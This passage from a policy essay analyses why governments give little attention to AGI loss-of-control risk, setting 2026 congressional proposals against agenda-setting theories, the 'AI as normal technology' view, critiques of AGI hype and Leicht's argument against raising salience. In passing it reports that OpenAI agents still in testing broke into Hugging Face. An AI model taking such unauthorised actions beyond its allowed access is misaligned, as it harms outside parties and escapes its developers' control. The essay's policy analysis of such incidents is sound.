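Some of the newer proposals name loss of control. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants companies to report when they lose control of autonomous agents, according to Crowell & Moring. Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones with little human involvement. But Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. Without him, the stronger bill would lose the bipartisan support that gave the earlier version some chance in the Senate.

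Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge of AI policy. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority. Jones and Baumgartner would see the committees' interest as part of how a neglected subject comes to get a lot of attention, though in the short run it could delay a bill.

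Even if Democrats agree, their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Congress can investigate, fund and delay, but the administration keeps all the AI policies it made without Congress. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January, though law firms that advise companies on new rules have some interest in saying so. The National Law Review thinks bills on children's online safety and chip exports are the most likely to pass, and that many other proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

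AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable started a campaign in early December to halt all work on the most advanced AI. The campaign has a budget of at least $1 million and borrows its approach from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, though, the main federal response was still the voluntary accord.

### Setting the two surges against Downs and Kingdon

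The first surge looks a lot like Downs's cycle. Alarm in the spring of 2023 was followed by confident summits in the autumn, and by the end of 2024 fear of extinction had fallen by ten points. The testing institutes survived after the excitement faded, as Downs expected of agencies created at a peak of attention, although their new names suggest their purpose had shifted.

His explanation, that people lose interest once they learn the costs, fits less well. In August 2025, well after Vance's speech in Paris, 68 percent of Americans still wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). The turn to competitiveness seems to have come more from a change of government and the race with China than from voters losing interest.

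It is too early to look for a decline in the second surge, and a fair test would need a long stretch with no new incidents. There are some early signs of the argument over trade-offs that should precede a decline. When Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence after the election, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports the exchange. Opponents have also attacked the people giving the warnings. In *AI #189*, Zvi regards these attacks as the main strategy for stopping the shift in opinion.

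The public might also lose interest in AI risk. A *New York Times* essay, relayed by Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, places fear of AI among recent existential alarms such as climate change and Covid. The essay adds that some of these panics will prove more far-sighted than others, so the fading of one is weak evidence about whether the danger was real.

Kingdon's framework has done better so far, but mostly by predicting that little would change. The July attack gave Congress a problem to address, and several bills were ready, including the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had introduced in June. But political support was missing, with the House away and the president opposed. The framework also helps explain the accord. The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's essay had already proposed independent audits, and the White House adopted the idea without giving it the force of law.

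The Nvidia scandal is a stricter comparison because it happened in the same months and the same Congress. Members already had at least four chip bills whose text they could attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. House leaders of both parties said they favoured adding chip restrictions. Nobody had agreed on what a bill about loss of control should contain, and there was no must-pass bill to attach it to. Kingdon would expect the chip limits to become law first.

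But Congress is slow about most things, and almost any theory would predict five months without a law on loss of control. The content of the first law will be better evidence. If Congress passes a version of the FRONTIER Act in 2027, that will fit Kingdon's claim that shocks help proposals that already exist. Strict limits that nobody had drafted before July 2026 would count against his framework.

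## Arguments that low attention is justified or useful

The lack of a law on loss of control is a failure only if governments should give AGI risk more attention. Some writers think governments give it about the right amount, or too much. Others accept that the danger is serious but expect that making it a major political issue would produce worse laws.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AGI deserves no special alarm is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both changed the world. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and expect its largest effects to take decades.

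Their reason is that invention is only the first of four steps, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt them, and finally organisations and governments change their procedures and laws to fit.

In a hypothetical example, the four steps might take one, two, five and ten years for an AI system that reads hospital scans, or 18 years in all. If a much smarter AI could do the inventing in a day, the other three steps would still take 17 years. A critic could answer that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the later work itself, such as writing the product's software. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the slowest parts are usually regulation and other constraints that better technology does not remove.

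*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gave some evidence that people were adopting AI slowly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024. Both figures are old, and adoption may have sped up since.

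Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would know AGI had arrived, even afterwards, because the idea is so imprecise. In *At a glance*, they summarise a May 2025 essay as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. If they are right, a legislator who ranks AGI below food prices is not making a mistake, because she will see AI's effects build up and have years to respond.

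But Narayanan and Kapoor do not advise governments to ignore AI. In 2026, Narayanan said that threats to humanity's existence were among the "valid things to worry about" (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*). He and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harms that nobody predicted. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), this includes monitoring risks, funding research on them and protecting democratic institutions. A legal scholar writes in Jotwell that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

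Some critics think the word "normal" hides how much Narayanan and Kapoor concede. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, argues that gradual early effects don't imply that AI is like past technologies. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting something like AGI to develop over the next few decades and replace people in much of their work. On that reading, his timeline could fit the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050.

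The larger disagreement is about how hard AI is to control. Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard", even if its goals don't match people's. They acknowledge that someone can accept their account of slow adoption and still reject this claim, because the two arguments are largely separate.

### The normal-technology view after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view is about how fast AI affects society rather than how fast AI improves. That is fair, so the stronger models of 2026 are weak evidence against it, and the incidents are better evidence.

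They had written that the benefits and risks of AI arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. No customer had adopted them, and no organisation had changed its procedures to suit them.

A defender of the normal-technology view could say that giving an agent tools and a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. The attack would then be a familiar kind of security failure, which better isolation could prevent. This is reasonable, but it means that deployment can begin inside the company. Rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would come too late, so legislators would still need to pay attention to AI development.

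Slow adoption also gives little protection against attackers. A hospital needs approvals and trained staff before it can use a new model, while a criminal may need only access to it. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk that required urgent action.

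Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reports an industry veteran's view that the hard part is fixing security flaws, not finding them. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people and organisations set the pace, but the delay in fixing flaws helps attackers. If a model finds 1,000 flaws in a week and companies can fix only 100, an attacker with a similar model can use the other 900. Anthropic limited Mythos to a few large companies, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that decisions about deployment can reduce a risk, but this would work only until a less careful developer had an equally capable model.

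The two authors admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, although they expect obstacles outside the technology to hold AI back even then. In August 2026 they reported, based on two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, but such results go out of date quickly. The thesis would be more clearly refuted if an AI company automated its research and then, within a year or two, transformed industries that normally take decades to change. Serious harm from an unreleased system would also count against it.

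They add that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about everything rather than slightly wrong. A legislator they persuade therefore still has a reason to take precautions in case they are wrong, because she may get little warning that their view has failed.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the bolder claim that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, which a single invention could refute. He made it in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He thinks superintelligence would take many more technical innovations, and he dismisses recursive self-improvement as an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. But the idea's age is not evidence against it, and he would need to identify a part of AI research that machines will be unable to do.

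### AGI as a sales pitch

Other critics believe politicians have already heard too much about AGI. In January 2025, at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project, SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, told Donald Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon", according to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* SoftBank was one of the companies behind the project, so Son was also promoting an investment.

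In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) argued that companies present each new model as a step towards AGI because their investors depend on that promise. He added that politicians with difficult problems and no quick solutions want to believe these companies. He warned that "when policymakers buy the hype, the public pays for it".

Salvaggio drew on a paper he had written with other researchers about how AGI misleads people as a goal. One problem is that nobody agrees on what AGI is, and a company can almost always claim progress towards a goal that vague. In a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Joe Biden's White House on AI, the definition kept changing and ended as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this could include a calculator.

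He also worries that politicians will put off decisions because they hope AGI will make them unnecessary. A government might approve more power-hungry data centres, for instance, because it expects AGI to solve climate change. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) adds that the promise is hard to test. If a critic points to the limits of today's language models, an AGI enthusiast can reply that AGI will be something completely new.

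Similar complaints followed Coxon's resignation. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objected that journalists had hardly questioned the source of his claims and had assumed that the people who build AI know best. It quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who has complained about how news outlets decide who counts as an AI expert. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* warned that apocalyptic stories could drown out more sober discussion. But it also called for independent experts to test and approve at least the more powerful systems, which is close to what several bills on loss of control would require.

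Much of Salvaggio's case concerns the promise of AGI rather than its danger, and politicians can give too much attention to the promise while neglecting the danger. Trump, for example, wants to win the race for superintelligence but dismisses the danger. Salvaggio could therefore be right about AGI hype even though few members of Congress have discussed loss of control.

His main statistic also supports less than his headline claims. In a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is about method rather than dates, so a researcher who thinks AGI needs one more important idea, and expects someone to have it by 2030, would belong to the 76 percent.

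A company's commercial motive creates a problem for people who sincerely believe the warnings, even though it doesn't show that the company's forecast is false. One reader of *AGI Hype*, a post arguing that the industry benefits from talk of existential risk, asked how to make policymakers listen to the whole argument. Policymakers seem to hear that AGI is imminent but ignore the conclusion that companies should stop building it.

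### A history of failed predictions

People have been predicting explosive technological progress for more than a century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) begins with the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 noticed that coal production doubled regularly and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

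The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, following an S-curve, but thinks new technologies take over and keep overall progress exponential. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

An S-curve and an exponential look almost the same at first and can easily be mistaken for each other. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 8 after three years and 1,024 after ten. If it instead follows a standard S-curve with a ceiling of 100, it reaches about 7.5 after three years and 91 after ten.

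Fisher and Severini also cite an estimate that research productivity, roughly the progress that a given amount of research produces, halves about every 13 years. If so, an AI that doubled every researcher's productivity would make up for only 13 years of decline. AI might raise productivity much more than that, but those who expect an explosion have to explain why it will.

Sceptics have made bad predictions too, and can put the ceiling on a technology's growth far too low. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to the growth of the internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at about 72 percent. In the United States it is now about 92 percent and still rising, though Modis had called his figure notional rather than scientific.

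Heads of AI companies have been wrong about much shorter-term forecasts. In January 2026, *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reviewed three forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk had expected chatbots to become smarter than people, Sam Altman had expected fully autonomous AI to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90 percent of all code. None of these had happened by then. Legislators have good reason to distrust the exact dates, but a forecast that comes true two years late would still matter a great deal to the laws they plan.

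The historical record therefore counts most against the claim that AGI is inevitable. Adams's mistake about coal is much weaker evidence on whether the chance of a catastrophe is large enough to justify action.

The claim that AGI diverts politicians from present harms is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on the public's concern, but nobody has measured the effect on legislators' time. The claim would look wrong if committees that took up loss of control held as many hearings as before on bias, fraud and jobs. The idea that warnings are marketing would also be less plausible if companies kept issuing warnings after earlier ones had led to costly, binding rules.

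### Leicht's case against raising salience

In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that campaigners who try to make AI a leading political issue will get worse laws. He does not doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, and he counts cyberattacks, biological misuse and unpredictable behaviour by AI agents among its most pressing risks.

He expects voters to notice that AI is important without seeing clearly what it does. Its benefits, such as faster drug discovery, will spread thinly through the economy, while an office closure will make the local news. The worst risks may give no clear sign before something goes wrong. Voters will therefore blame AI for whatever is already bothering them, including any rise in unemployment, whatever its cause.

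Politicians will use AI to argue for what they already wanted. Leicht thinks Bernie Sanders took up the idea of a pause because it suited his long campaign against corporate power, and that Josh Hawley attacks AI companies because he already opposed big technology firms. Support for AI rules will depend on how well the issue serves these older causes and how voters feel about the economy, rather than on how dangerous AI systems are. Jain's survey partly supports this, since most voters who made AI a priority did not think extinction likely.

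Low political attention helps most with laws that have to be precise. A badly designed safety law could be worse than none, because heavy restrictions on releasing AI systems may lead companies to use their best ones only internally, where the public has less influence over them. Leicht puts international treaties in the same category, and thinks experts and officials should work out such measures quietly, before politicians take public positions they can't easily abandon.

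He does not want every AI issue kept quiet. Large-scale help for workers who lose their jobs would need strong public support. Public anger is also effective at blocking policies, and he cites the coalition that defeated attempts to ban state AI laws. Its members ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear extinction, and they did not agree on what they wanted instead.

When publicity is unavoidable, Leicht recommends preparing proposals that politicians can adopt when they need one. For example, a left-wing politician who wants AI companies to pay for lost jobs might accept a general rise in corporate taxes, which Leicht considers much better policy than a tax on the amount of text AI systems process. Elsewhere, he suggests that donors on both sides use their money to persuade politicians to talk about something else for a while.

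He also warns the industry that if companies block every moderate rule, the experts who wanted those rules will turn to populists, who care much less about whether the industry survives. The companies would gain a few months without regulation and then face much harsher laws.

His argument depends on both the chance of passing a law and the law's effect on the danger. Suppose a quiet, precise bill has a 30 percent chance of passing and would cut the danger by 10 percent. A loud campaign has a 60 percent chance of producing a law, but that law is equally likely to cut the danger by 10 percent or raise it by 5 percent. If the danger stays the same when no law passes, the quiet bill would cut it by an average of 3 percent, and the loud campaign by 1.5 percent.

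Quiet bill: 0.3 × 10 = 3 percent less danger on average

Loud campaign: 0.6 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5) = 1.5 percent less danger on average

The quiet bill is better on these invented numbers, but the loud campaign would be better if lobbyists cut the bill's chance of passing to less than 15 percent. Short timelines could also favour the loud campaign, since patient negotiation might finish too late to help.

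### Whether voters should wait

Leicht's plan would delay the public's say on a technology that might kill them, which he admits worries him. He argues that voters elect representatives to work on problems and can judge the results afterwards. He wants to give officials until about the next presidential election, in 2028, and says the public will get its say in any case.

However, voters can't judge a politician's record on an issue they don't know about. If donors have persuaded candidates not to mention loss of control, a voter in 2028 may be unable to tell careful compromise from neglect. Spending money to keep a subject out of politics also closely resembles the covert control that critics of nondecision-making describe. AI companies have far more money for this than most groups that want stricter rules, and they could use the same quiet period to prevent any action.

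Delay is also riskier for AGI than for most issues, because voters can end a mistaken tax at the next election but cannot reverse a permanent loss of control. Leicht would answer that a bad law passed in a panic might make such a loss more likely. The democratic objection doesn't settle that question, but it means he has to show that quiet negotiation is producing results.

### Whether the industry would compromise without pressure

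Many campaigners think companies will spend whatever it takes to avoid rules until voters are angry. Leicht considers this a rational response to companies that refuse every compromise. But he rejects the comparison with tobacco, where small groups faced a rich industry. Supporters of AI rules now have well-funded organisations, good proposals and access to officials. He thinks the prospect of public anger should be enough to make companies negotiate, without campaigners having to stir it up.

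That prospect has to be believable, though. If every campaigner followed his advice and kept quiet, companies would have much less to fear and less reason to compromise, so his strategy works best when some campaigners still speak out.

The events of 2026 give each side some support. Trahan's stricter version of the FRONTIER Act followed the surge of attention, and by the end of November it had not won her Republican co-author's support. Leicht would expect this, but a stricter bill may also be the right response to new evidence of danger.

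On the other hand, Congress passed no law on advanced AI in the quieter years before July, and leading companies did not offer to admit independent evaluators or sign the White House accord until September, when public alarm was high. Public pressure seems to have won more from the companies than quiet negotiation had, but only voluntary promises.

The new Congress will be a better test of Leicht's argument. If it passes a precise law on testing and on companies' internal use of AI while voters are paying close attention, he will have been too pessimistic about public pressure. If attention fades and companies still block moderate bills, his hope for quiet compromise will look mistaken. A popular but badly written law that led companies to keep their most capable systems out of public view would be strong evidence that he was right.
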